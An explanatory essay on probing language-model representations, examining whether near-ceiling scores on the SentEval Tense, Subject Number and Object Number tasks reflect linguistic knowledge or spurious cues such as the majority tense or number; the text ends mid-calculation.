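# Ceiling effects in probing: tense, subject number and object number as evidence of linguistic knowledge

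## Probes, layers and the three tasks

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal states. A researcher runs text through a trained network, such as a language model, and saves the lists of numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then trains a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some property of the text, such as the tense of a sentence or the part of speech of a word, from those numbers alone. If the probe mostly gets new sentences right, researchers usually conclude that the numbers contained information about that property.

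Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors, and to work from 2016 on the hidden states of a translation system. Many later studies of whole sentences use ten datasets that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) released in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. Three of the ten concern the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and the number of the object. Probes can score so high on these three at every layer of a model that some researchers leave them out.

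### Layers and representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, an ordered list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The model first looks up the vectors for the tokens in its input, then passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer is one round of processing. The layers share the same design, but each has its own trained weights.

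In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the old vector; each adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, write the update like this (leaving out a rescaling step), where x(l) is the vector that enters layer l:

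x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feedforward(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information in the vector at an early layer can still be there at a late one, unless a layer in between cancels it.

A representation is the vector that a model computes for a word or sentence at a given layer. This is simple enough for a word, but a transformer produces one vector per token rather than one per sentence, so researchers have to choose how to represent a sentence. Some average the token vectors. In models that process text from left to right, a common choice is the vector of the last token, because only that vector can depend on the whole sentence. Researchers rarely had to make this choice in 2018, because the encoders they studied were designed to produce a single vector for each sentence.

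### One probing run

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran probes on five language models, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Their set-up is typical, and it is easiest to follow with a single property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

The run starts with a labeled sentence, such as Conneau and colleagues' example "The hobbits waited patiently", which has the label "plural". The researcher feeds the sentence to the model and stores the last token's vector at every layer, so one sentence yields 32 vectors, all with the same label. Doing this for 100,000 sentences produces 32 tables, one per layer, each with 100,000 rows of 4,096 numbers and a column of labels.

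For each table, the researcher trains a new classifier to predict the label from the numbers. Training changes only the classifier's weights, and the language model never receives the labels. The researcher then tests the classifier on sentences that were not used in training. The share it labels correctly is the accuracy for that layer. Plotting the 32 accuracies against depth gives a curve, which may rise, fall, peak in the middle or stay flat.

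The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the total passes a threshold. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used linear probes on the last token's vector to compare what each layer contains with how well it predicts brain recordings. The 2024 study used a slightly larger probe, a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, and trained it five times per layer from different random starting points, which makes 160 classifiers for one task on one 32-layer model.

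Belinkov's review gives a more formal description. In it, f is the model, f_l(x) is its representation of the input x at layer l, and g is the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z. The accuracy of g depends on g, on f, on the data used to train f, and on the dataset used to train and test g. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that the number is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. A high score might reflect a rich representation, a powerful probe, or a dataset with an easy way to the right answer.

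### What researchers conclude from a high score

Researchers usually infer from a classifier's success that a model's representations encode the property it predicts. The 2018 paper by Conneau and colleagues opens with the example of a classifier trained to predict tense from a model's sentence vectors. If the classifier succeeds, they say, the model is "storing readable tense information" in those vectors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says more cautiously that high accuracy on held-out examples suggests that the representations encode information about the property. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) goes a little further and speaks of the representations encoding "linguistic knowledge".

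Plotting a probe's accuracy by layer also supports conclusions about where in the model something happens. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) quotes a well-known example. In 2019 Jawahar and colleagues ran all ten of the 2018 tasks on BERT, an early transformer, and concluded that it holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That kind of argument depends on accuracy peaking at particular layers, so it doesn't work when a probe does equally well at every layer.

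Zhang and colleagues state that probing measures whether a property can be decoded from a vector, and that high accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property. That limit applies to every probing task. The doubt about tense and number is more basic, because a high score may not even show that the vector contains the property itself rather than something that usually occurs with it.

### The ten SentEval tasks

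The ten datasets are part of SentEval, a toolkit for evaluating sentence representations. Conneau and colleagues wanted each task to isolate one simple property, because a practical task such as judging sentiment requires so many skills that success on it is hard to explain. They sorted the tasks into three groups. Several of the tasks involve a parse tree, a diagram of how a sentence's phrases nest inside one another.

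| Task | Group | What the probe has to predict | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen (sentence length) | Surface | The number of words in the sentence, in bins | 6 |
| WC (word content) | Surface | Which one of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | 1,000 |
| BShift (bigram shift) | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 |
| TreeDepth | Syntactic | The longest path from the root of the parse tree to a leaf | 8 |
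| TopConst (top constituents) | Syntactic | The sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree | 20 |
| Tense | Semantic | Whether the main clause's verb is present or past | 2 |
| SubjNum (subject number) | Semantic | Whether the main clause's subject is singular or plural | 2 |
| ObjNum (object number) | Semantic | Whether the main clause's direct object is singular or plural | 2 |
| SOMO (semantic odd man out) | Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb has taken the place of the original one | 2 |
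| CoordInv (coordination inversion) | Semantic | Whether two coordinate clauses stand in reverse order | 2 |

Some papers call the tense task Past Present. The three tasks are still in use. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026), which proposes a new way of building sentence representations, treats Past Present, Subject Number and Object Number as measures of semantic information and compares its probe accuracy on them with that of other models.

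### How the designers built Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum

The sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of novels. Conneau and colleagues kept sentences of 5 to 28 words and ran them through the Stanford Parser, a program that tags each word's part of speech and works out the sentence's grammatical structure. For Tense, a sentence is labeled "present" if the main clause's verb is tagged VBP or VBZ, the tags for present-tense forms, and "past" if it is tagged VBD. For the two number tasks, the label is singular if the relevant noun is tagged NN and plural if it is tagged NNS. No one labeled the sentences by hand, and a later hand check of a sample found some parser errors.

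Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, plus another 10,000 for tuning the probe. Both classes are equally common, so blind guessing gives 50 percent. Here is an invented sentence for each task, with the label that the datasets' rules would give it:

- Tense: "The guard who watches the gate and keeps the keys fell asleep." Past.
- SubjNum: "The keys to the old cabinet hung beside the stove." Plural.
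- ObjNum: "The twins carried a basket past the stables." Singular.

To prevent probes from relying on memorised vocabulary, the designers also ensured that no word is a target in both the training and the test sentences. The target is the verb or noun that determines the label. If "fell" is the main verb of a training sentence, for example, it is not the main verb of any test sentence. A probe therefore cannot succeed by memorising the past-tense main verbs in the training sentences. Shi and colleagues introduced the tense task in 2016, but it was not clear to Conneau and colleagues whether the earlier version had this safeguard.

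It does not apply to the other words in the sentence, so non-target verbs such as "watches" and "keeps" can appear on both sides of the split.

We can expect these tasks to require some knowledge of sentence structure. In the sentence about the guard, two of the three verbs are in the present tense, but the answer is "past" because "watches" and "keeps" belong to a relative clause and "fell" is the verb of the main clause. In the sentence about the keys, most of the nouns are singular but the subject is plural, and "basket" stands between two plurals. Someone who knew only which word forms appear in these sentences, and not how they fit together, would have to guess. According to Conneau and colleagues, a model must capture tense or number and also extract information about the main clause and its arguments (its subject and object).

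They classed the tasks as semantic for a different reason. A model that treats each word as a single unit has no access to endings such as "-ed" or "-s", so they thought it must rely on what the sentence describes, such as whether an event took place in the past. They conceded that the line between syntactic and semantic tasks is somewhat arbitrary. Their reason is also weaker for current models, whose tokens are often pieces of words, so an ending can be its own token.

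Many sentences, however, can be labelled correctly without finding the subject. "The hobbits waited patiently" contains one noun, so a probe that only detects whether a plural noun is present will get it right. How much a high score on SubjNum means therefore depends on the proportion of sentences like the one about the keys.

### Ceiling effects and spurious correlations

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates the things it is supposed to compare. An exam on which nearly everyone gets full marks may show that the class has learned the material, but it cannot rank the students. Probing is used to compare layers or models. If a probe scores 97 percent at layer 3 and 98 percent at layer 30, the scores give little help in finding where the model computes the tense of a sentence. A second model with the same scores will look identical even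 if it handles tense quite differently.

A ceiling effect makes high scores hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why they are high. A more serious concern is that they may result from a spurious correlation, which is a regularity in the data that predicts the label without being the property that the task is meant to test. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes spurious correlations as features that are useful in the training data but unreliable elsewhere, and gives a toy example with restaurant reviews. Every review is about pizza or sushi, and is either positive or negative. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. When α is 0, the dish carries no information about the verdict. When α is 0.6, a program that uses only the dish, and answers "positive" for pizza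 and "negative" for sushi, is right 80 percent of the time. The program has not learned to recognize praise, so it will do badly on reviews from a town that prefers sushi.

Eisenstein distinguishes two senses of "spurious". In the statistical sense, any single word that predicts the label counts as spurious, "delicious" as much as "pizza". In the causal sense, a word's link to the label is spurious if changing the word leaves the correct label the same. A glowing review stays positive when "pizza" is changed to "sushi", so that link is spurious, but it becomes negative when "delicious" is changed to "greasy". The causal sense is the useful one for Tense. In the sentence about the guard, the correct label is still "past" if "watches" becomes "watched", but it changes to "present" if "fell" becomes "falls". Any help that a probe gets from verbs outside the main clause is therefore spurious,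 however reliable it may be in novels, where neighbouring verbs tend to share a tense.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter but only in context. Punctuation in a film review is irrelevant to the verdict, but even an ideal reader has to consider a negation word, though it does not settle the verdict alone. The presence of a past-tense verb somewhere in the sentence is a feature of the second kind. The Tense dataset labels a sentence "past" only if it contains such a verb, so even a perfectly competent probe would depend on this feature. It would also need to tell whether the verb belongs to the main clause. A probe that couldn't do this could still score well if the verbs in most sentences agree in tense.

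Near-ceiling accuracy at every layer on the three tasks may come from correlations in the data rather than from representations that mark the main verb, the subject or the object. Cheng and colleagues dropped all three tasks from their 2024 study for this reason, writing that the ceiling effects suggested "the models could latch onto spurious correlations in the data". If they are right, a probe can score almost perfectly on Tense by picking up the tense that most of the verbs share, and the score is not evidence that the model has identified the main clause.

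## What a high, flat accuracy curve can mean

Spurious correlations can produce a high, flat curve, but so can at least three other causes. In some of those cases, the representations do encode the property.

### Four explanations

English marks number and tense on the word itself. "Keys" is plural and "fell" is past in almost any sentence. A model's embedding layer looks up a vector for each form before the first layer runs, so a probe may find the property there, and later layers only have to preserve it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) measured this in BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Linear probes on nouns and visible verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer, including the embedding layer. They also probed verbs hidden behind a mask token, which is the same whatever word it replaces. There, the embedding layer held no information about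 number, and the amount rose over the first seven layers.

Newer models give flat curves too. Li and Subramani (2025) tested 19 models on English in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Their linear probes predicted a word's inflection (plural or past tense, for example) with roughly 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer, while accuracy at predicting the word's base form fell with depth.

In both studies the probe received the vector of the word it had to classify. A probe for Tense instead receives one vector for the whole sentence, with no indication of which verb heads the main clause. If that vector is an average of word embeddings, it mixes the tense marking of all the verbs. If it is the last token's vector, then at the embedding layer it usually represents a full stop, and attention has to bring in the tense of the verb. Marking on the word can therefore explain a nearly flat curve for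 sentences with a single verb. In the sentence about the guard, which contains "watches", "keeps" and "fell", the model or the probe also has to select the main-clause verb.

A probe could also score well without that selection by using a correlated cue. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85 percent accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be recognizing the word rather than its category. In the Tense data, the obvious candidate is the majority cue, the tense of most verbs in the sentence. An average of word embeddings contains that cue from the start. If the probe relies on it, accuracy should drop sharply on conflict sentences, where the majority cue and the correct label differ. A simple count of past and present forms should also score almost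 as well as the probe.

The probe may also learn the linguistic distinction itself. With a hidden layer and enough labeled sentences, it might learn which forms are past and how to weigh them, even if the model had only kept the words distinguishable. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this with arbitrarily labeled tasks that "can only be learned by the probe itself". If this happens with Tense, accuracy should depend heavily on probe size and the amount of training data, and much less on which network supplied the vectors.

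A high, flat curve can also mean that the test is too easy. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and similar models with one-hot vectors, which encode a word's identity and nothing else. One-hot vectors did better than BERT's at part-of-speech labeling when the simplest probes were favored, because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech. BERT and similar models did much better on full sentence parsing. Li and Subramani raise a similar possibility about their own results, since identifying a word's base form means choosing among far more classes than identifying its inflection. If the Tense task is too easy in this sense, layers with identical scores on it should score differently on a harder task about tense.

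The explanations overlap. Tense may be too easy because English marks it on every verb and neighboring verbs tend to share a tense. A researcher cannot tell the explanations apart from the curve alone, because only the layer varies along it. Distinguishing them requires changing the sentences, the labels, the probe or the network.

### A failed comparison and an unsupported claim

A ceiling effect makes the comparison between layers uninformative, while a spurious correlation undermines the claim that any layer encodes the property. Cheng and colleagues move from one problem to the other within a sentence, but either can occur without the other.

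Probe accuracy can reach a ceiling without a spurious correlation. Suppose a test set of 10,000 sentences includes 2,000 conflict sentences. At layer 3 the probe is right on 98.0 percent of the conflict sentences and 98.0 percent of the rest, and at layer 30 both figures are 98.2 percent. The majority cue cannot account for these scores, since it gives the wrong answer on every conflict sentence. But the comparison between the layers is almost useless, because a gap of 0.2 points is about the size of the standard error of the difference between two such scores, if we treat them as independent.

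Now suppose the majority cue matches the label in 80 percent of sentences, and the representations contain the cue but nothing further about the main verb. If a probe reads the cue correctly with probability r, its accuracy is

0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)

because misreading the cue gives the right answer on a conflict sentence. Let r be 0.70 at layer 3 and 0.95 at layer 15. Accuracy climbs from 62 to 77 percent. The curve stays well below the ceiling and separates the layers nicely, and it would look like good evidence that the model works out the main verb's tense in its middle layers. All it tracks is the cue.

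The same arithmetic exposes a gap in the inference from a ceiling to a spurious correlation. A probe that uses only a cue cannot beat the cue. If conflict sentences make up a share c of the test set and overall accuracy is a, then accuracy on the conflict sentences is at least

(a − (1 − c)) / c

which is the value we get by assuming that the probe makes no mistakes anywhere else. With a = 0.97 and c = 0.10, the minimum is 70 percent, so the probe must be using something besides the majority cue. With c = 0.03 the minimum is zero, and the cue could explain the whole score. A very high score therefore rules out weak cues. It supports the suspicion about Tense only if the data contain a cue, or a combination of cues, about as accurate as the probe.

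### Can a deeper layer contain more information?

Researchers who plot accuracy by layer usually want to know where information about a property appears. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this question has a trivial answer if "information" is used in its technical sense.

Their argument starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty about a label T in bits:

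H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Tense has two equally common labels, so its entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and a representation R is the amount by which knowing R reduces that uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average log loss is never smaller than it, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe for Tense that always gives its answer a probability of 0.97 and is right 97 percent of the time has a loss of 0.19 bits. The representation therefore contains at least 0.81 bits of Tense's 1 bit of entropy. A better probe gives a tighter bound, which is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, despite the usual preference for simple ones. They regard the question of whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task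 as a "false dichotomy".

The next step is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. For a sentence S and any function f, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Processing can lose information about the label but cannot create any. A layer's vectors are a function of the sentence, so

I(label; layer) ≤ I(label; sentence)

Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Recovery is itself a function, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. On this definition, the search for syntax in them is "nonsensical".

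*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption for models that read from left to right. Two different prompts give different last-token vectors, except for a set of weight settings that random initialization has probability zero of hitting. Training by gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no matching last-token vectors at any layer. They then reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error, using the vectors at every position rather than only the last.

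The inequality between layers applies to all of a layer's vectors taken together. A single token's vector can gain information with depth because attention brings in information from other tokens, as with the masked verbs in BERT. But once attention has run, the last token's vector in a left-to-right model identifies the whole sentence. The mutual information curve for Tense is therefore flat at its maximum, in both trained networks and networks with random weights.

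So a probe's accuracy must instead measure how easily that probe can extract the label. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. Under their assumption, one can recover the word, and hence its fastText vector, from BERT's vector, so BERT's vector must contain at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages, their probes extracted slightly less of this information from BERT than from fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set, and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

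### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but draw the opposite lesson, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." A unique serial number for each sentence would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but it would be far less useful to anyone who wanted to know the tense.

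They build instead on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who define information relative to a set V of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

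I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the input can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plaintext have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader with ordinary language skills can work out the topic only from the plaintext.

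The same thing can happen with Tense, for example in sentences with one past and one present verb. Let x be +1 if the past verb comes first and −1 if it comes second, and let y be +1 if the main verb comes first and −1 if it comes second. The correct label is "past" exactly when x and y are equal. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and an early layer stores x and y as separate numbers. That layer contains the full bit of information about the label, but the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer stores the product xy, a linear probe can read off the label, and the usable information is 1 bit. The network has combined x and y between the two layers without receiving any new information about the sentence.

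On this definition, a rising curve is informative again, and a flat one means that the probe can extract the label about equally well at every layer. Neither shows which cues the probe relies on, because any cue that predicts the label counts as usable information about it. The definition therefore helps us compare layers but does not solve the problem of spurious correlations.

Hewitt and colleagues partly address that problem by training one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation. The difference between their results is what the representation adds. They tested parts of speech in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with the embedding layer as the baseline. The ordinary curve fell in the later layers, but the information that the embedding layer could not supply persisted much deeper. A flat curve could hide a similar shift, with information from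 word forms fading while information from context grows. For Tense, the average of the word embeddings would be a natural baseline, since it contains the majority cue. The ceiling would still limit what this method could show, because if the baseline already predicted the label with a loss of 0.19 bits, no layer could add more than 0.19 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the researchers who made the original argument, revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that it describes what happens with unlimited data, when nobody would need a pretrained model. They instead measure how much a representation improves a learner's predictions after a given number of examples. Processing can increase this quantity. It can also be negative, as it was when BERT's large vectors led to worse predictions than no representation at all with very little data.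 Under suitable technical conditions, it approaches usable information as the number of examples grows. Probes that are equally accurate across layers after training on 100,000 sentences might therefore differ in accuracy after training on 500.

A flat curve from one fixed probe design could also be partly a product of that design. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports that different representations do best with different probes, and proposes scoring each representation by its best result across a family of probes.

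### From decodable to known

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probing performance to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, often without defining these terms. "Linguistic knowledge" is a stronger description than any of them, and for Tense it covers two separate abilities, telling past forms from present forms and finding the verb of the main clause.

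Telling the forms apart is part of knowing English, even if it is largely a matter of memory. Pimentel and colleagues similarly object to methods that penalise memorisation, since people also learn words by memorising them. If a flat curve comes from marking on the word, it supports the claim that the model distinguishes "fell" from "falls". To show that the model also finds the main verb, the probe would have to succeed on conflict sentences using information that a list of the words does not supply.

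High probing accuracy also leaves open whether the model uses the information. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can decode it but the model does not use it. This sense of "spurious" differs from that of a spurious correlation in the data.

A high score also does not show how much the property contributes to the representation. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues could decode the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but they do not conclude from this which of the two shapes the vectors more. Their encoding probe instead predicts the vector from a list of features, and they measure how much the error grows when they remove one. Applied to Tense, this could show whether the main verb's tense explains anything in the vectors that the majority cue does not.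 The method is still observational, as they acknowledge, and could not show that the model uses either the tense or the cue.

Researchers can test a model without a probe by looking at its predictions. If it gives "hang" a higher probability than "hangs" after "The keys to the old cabinet", it is sensitive to the number of the subject. But as *Language Models as Models of Language* notes, such experiments generally do not show how the model represents that information internally. To claim that a particular layer holds knowledge of the subject's number, a researcher would need evidence from both probes and predictions, and an experiment that connects the two by changing the representation and checking whether the prediction also changes.

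## Word statistics, simple baselines and label errors in the datasets

A very high score on Tense is suspicious only if the data contain a cue about as accurate as the probe, and they do. Conneau and colleagues counted how often the label matches the majority cue, which is the tense or number of most verbs or nouns in the sentence. It matches in 95.2 percent of the Tense test sentences, but in only 75.9 percent of the SubjNum sentences and 78.7 percent of the ObjNum sentences.

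About one Tense sentence in 21 is a conflict sentence, compared with roughly one in four for SubjNum and one in five for ObjNum. The invented sentences about the guard, the keys and the twins are all conflict sentences. The gap between tense and number isn't surprising, because novelists usually keep to one tense from clause to clause, while the number of the subject doesn't have to match the number of other nouns nearby.

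The share of agreements includes every sentence with a single tensed verb, because the cue and the property are then the same thing. Such sentences are probably common, since the Tense sentences average only about 13 tokens, according to *RuSentEval* (Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Russian counterpart to the English datasets. Conneau and colleagues also give no rule for ties, such as a sentence with one singular and one plural noun. If they counted ties as disagreements, the cue is uninformative rather than wrong in some of the "conflict" sentences.

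### Baselines that ignore word order

Conneau and colleagues used two baselines that ignore word order to test whether a classifier can pick up cues in a sentence's words. The first is Naive Bayes, a text classification method. It learns from the training sentences how strongly each word is associated with each label, then combines the evidence from the words in a new sentence as if they were independent. The second averages the fastText vectors of the words in a sentence and trains a probe on the average.

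The table lists these baselines with other scores, all in percent. The character-sequence row comes from Mikhailov and colleagues, and the other rows come from Conneau and colleagues. The translation row covers nine encoders, from three designs each trained separately to translate English into French, German and Finnish.

| | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with the majority cue | 95.2 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
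| Sentence length alone | 56.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Naive Bayes, single words | 77.7 | 68.9 | 64.0 |
| Naive Bayes, with word pairs | 75.9 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Character sequences, linear classifier | 84.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Translation encoders, lowest to highest | 87.9–90.5 | 86.8–91.4 | 85.3–89.7 |
| Label bound | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 |

Naive Bayes does far better than chance even though no word is a target in both the training and the test sentences. It associates the past most strongly with verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced", and the present with verbs such as "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns". An invented example is the test sentence "Marta winced when he lied." No training sentence has "winced" as its main verb, but "lied" may have appeared in many training sentences beside other past-tense main verbs, which is enough to suggest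 the answer "past". Other nouns in a sentence can similarly indicate the number of the target noun, but less reliably, because nouns in a sentence match in number less often than verbs match in tense.

The training data may contain "winced" itself in a subordinate clause of a sentence whose main verb is in the past tense, and the classifier can learn from that too.

Classifiers can also get around the safeguard by using spelling. Mikhailov and colleagues trained classifiers on sequences of one to four characters and got 84.2 percent on Tense and about 79 percent on both number tasks. Such a classifier can recognize "winced" as past tense even if the word is missing from its training data, because thousands of other words there end in "-ed". They conclude that most of the semantic tasks "can be solved using sub-word features". Word vectors help in a similar way. In fastText, the vectors for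 past-tense forms share some features, so a probe can recognize an unfamiliar form by its resemblance to familiar ones, and the average of a sentence's word vectors reflects its most common tense or number.

The accuracy of averaged vectors depends on the experimental setup. Mikhailov and colleagues ran their own version with a linear classifier and scored 81.2 percent on Tense, 76.6 on SubjNum and 72.8 on ObjNum, five to seven points below the linear results in the 2018 paper. The two groups used different fastText vectors and training settings.

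On Tense, the 2018 average of word vectors scores about as well as the encoders trained to translate. The task therefore can't distinguish a network that processes the whole sentence in order from an average that ignores word order. The number tasks can, since even the weakest of the nine translation encoders beats the average by almost five points on SubjNum and by more than five on ObjNum.

In Russian, averaged fastText vectors with a linear classifier reached 95.0 percent on subject number, while the best layers of five multilingual language models reached between 90.5 and 94.9 percent. Russian marks number on many verbs and adjectives as well as on nouns, so a sentence often shows the subject's number in several places. A score of 95 percent on this dataset is therefore no evidence that a model has identified which noun is the subject.

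### Natural redundancy and confounds

Conneau and colleagues knew about this and did not consider it a flaw. They wrote that, because the target words do not recur, the baselines reflect "the redundancies one expects in natural language data" and not a confound. They were more confident in their slides for a 2018 conference. There they called the tasks "horse-free", presumably after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and said they had carefully removed obvious biases, such as words highly predictive of a class. That is hard to reconcile with a Naive Bayes score of 77.7 percent on Tense, which comes entirely from words that predict the class.

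Whether redundancy is a confound depends on what we want the score to show. The designers did not create the cue, and a human reader who missed the main verb could sensibly guess its tense from the other verbs. If the claim is only that a vector contains information about the tense of a sentence as a whole, redundancy is not a confound.

But the 2018 paper makes a stronger claim, that an encoder must also extract information about the main clause. For Tense this is wrong, because a classifier that counted tensed verbs perfectly but could not identify the main clause could score 95.2 percent. The cue is equally a problem for this claim whether it comes from ordinary English or from careless sampling, and it is spurious in Eisenstein's causal sense in both cases.

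### How much the majority cue can explain

The 2018 paper does not calculate how much of a probe's score the majority cue could account for, but the published shares are enough for a rough calculation. Let q be the share of sentences in which the cue agrees with the label. Let a₁ be the probe's accuracy on those sentences and a₀ its accuracy on the conflict sentences. Overall accuracy is then

A = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀

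The minimum for a₀ again comes from setting a₁ to 1:

a₀ ≥ (A − q) / (1 − q)

For a probe that scores 95 percent, the results are:

- Tense: (0.95 − 0.952) / 0.048 is slightly below zero, so the minimum is 0 percent.
- SubjNum: (0.95 − 0.759) / 0.241 gives a minimum of 79 percent.
- ObjNum: (0.95 − 0.787) / 0.213 gives a minimum of 77 percent.

The Tense probe could misclassify all 480 or so conflict sentences in the test set and still score 95 percent. A SubjNum probe with the same score must classify at least 79 percent of its conflict sentences correctly. In practice the figure is higher, because no real probe is perfect on the other sentences. If it gets 97 percent of those right, it must get 89 percent of the conflict sentences right.

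Above 95 percent on Tense, the minimum accuracy on conflict sentences rises quickly with the overall score. One percentage point is 100 test sentences, about a fifth of all the conflict sentences, so the minimum is 38 percent for a score of 97 and 79 percent for a score of 99. Calling Tense a ceiling task without giving the exact scores therefore omits the most important number here.

The best translation encoder on SubjNum scored 91.4 percent, so by the same calculation it must have been right on at least 64 percent of the conflict sentences. The best score on ObjNum was 89.7 percent, which gives a minimum of 52 percent, so neither encoder can have relied on the majority cue alone.

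The majority cue is thus enough to produce a score of 95 percent on Tense, but it could only partly explain such a score on the other two tasks. A probe that found the main verb every time would score at least as well on Tense, so we can't tell from the score alone which method a probe used. Still, Cheng and colleagues gave a single reason for dropping all three tasks, and at 95 percent that reason is much better supported for Tense than for subject or object number.

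### Cues that could fill the gap

A probe can outperform the majority cue without using sentence structure. On SubjNum, averaged word vectors score 82.1 percent, about six points above the majority share. Averaging discards word order, so the probe can't identify the subject by its position. Part of the difference could come from ties, where a guess is right half the time. The rest would have to come from other words.

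Determiners can reveal a noun's number. "A" and "an" go only with singular nouns, while "these" and "several" go with plural ones. Determiners are especially useful for ObjNum because objects often follow an article, as in "carried a basket". Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) found in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* that articles were among the tokens that contributed most to an ObjNum probe's decisions.

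Verb agreement can indicate the subject's number. "Is", "was" and "has" usually go with a singular subject, and "are", "were" and "have" with a plural one. This cue is often missing in the past tense, where English verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for both numbers. For example, "hung" doesn't show whether the subject is "key" or "keys". Pronouns such as "his" and "their" can also indicate the subject's number.

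Encoders that process words in order also have access to word position. The subject is often the first noun in an English sentence, and the direct object is often the first noun after the main verb. Taking the first noun as the subject gives the correct subject number for "The keys to the old cabinet hung beside the stove", where the majority cue fails, but the wrong number for "Behind the houses a dog barked."

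Some of these cues are more spurious than others. A verb's number depends on its subject's number, so a probe that relies on "were" is using a real consequence of the property, even if it never locates the noun. A positional rule is a crude approximation to grammar. Counting nouns neither detects a consequence of subject number nor approximates grammar. The 2018 paper has no baseline that combines all of these cues, though one would be useful. To explain a score of 95 percent on SubjNum, the combined cues would have to give the right answer in at least 79 percent of the sentences where the majority cue does not.

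### Errors in the labels

So far we have assumed that the parser's labels are correct. Conneau and colleagues (2018) estimated how often they were wrong. One of them, who had linguistic training, checked 200 random test sentences from each task. The parser's annotation was correct for 170 of the Tense sentences, 176 of the SubjNum sentences and 173 of the ObjNum sentences. Those counts give the label bounds of 85, 88 and 86.5 percent.

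The figures listed as "Hum. Eval." in the paper's results table are the parser's accuracy as judged by a human. No human took the test, but the label is easy to misread. Mohebbi and colleagues, for example, refer to the "low human performance" on SubjNum.

With only 200 sentences per task, the bounds are rough. The standard error of a share p estimated from n sentences is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

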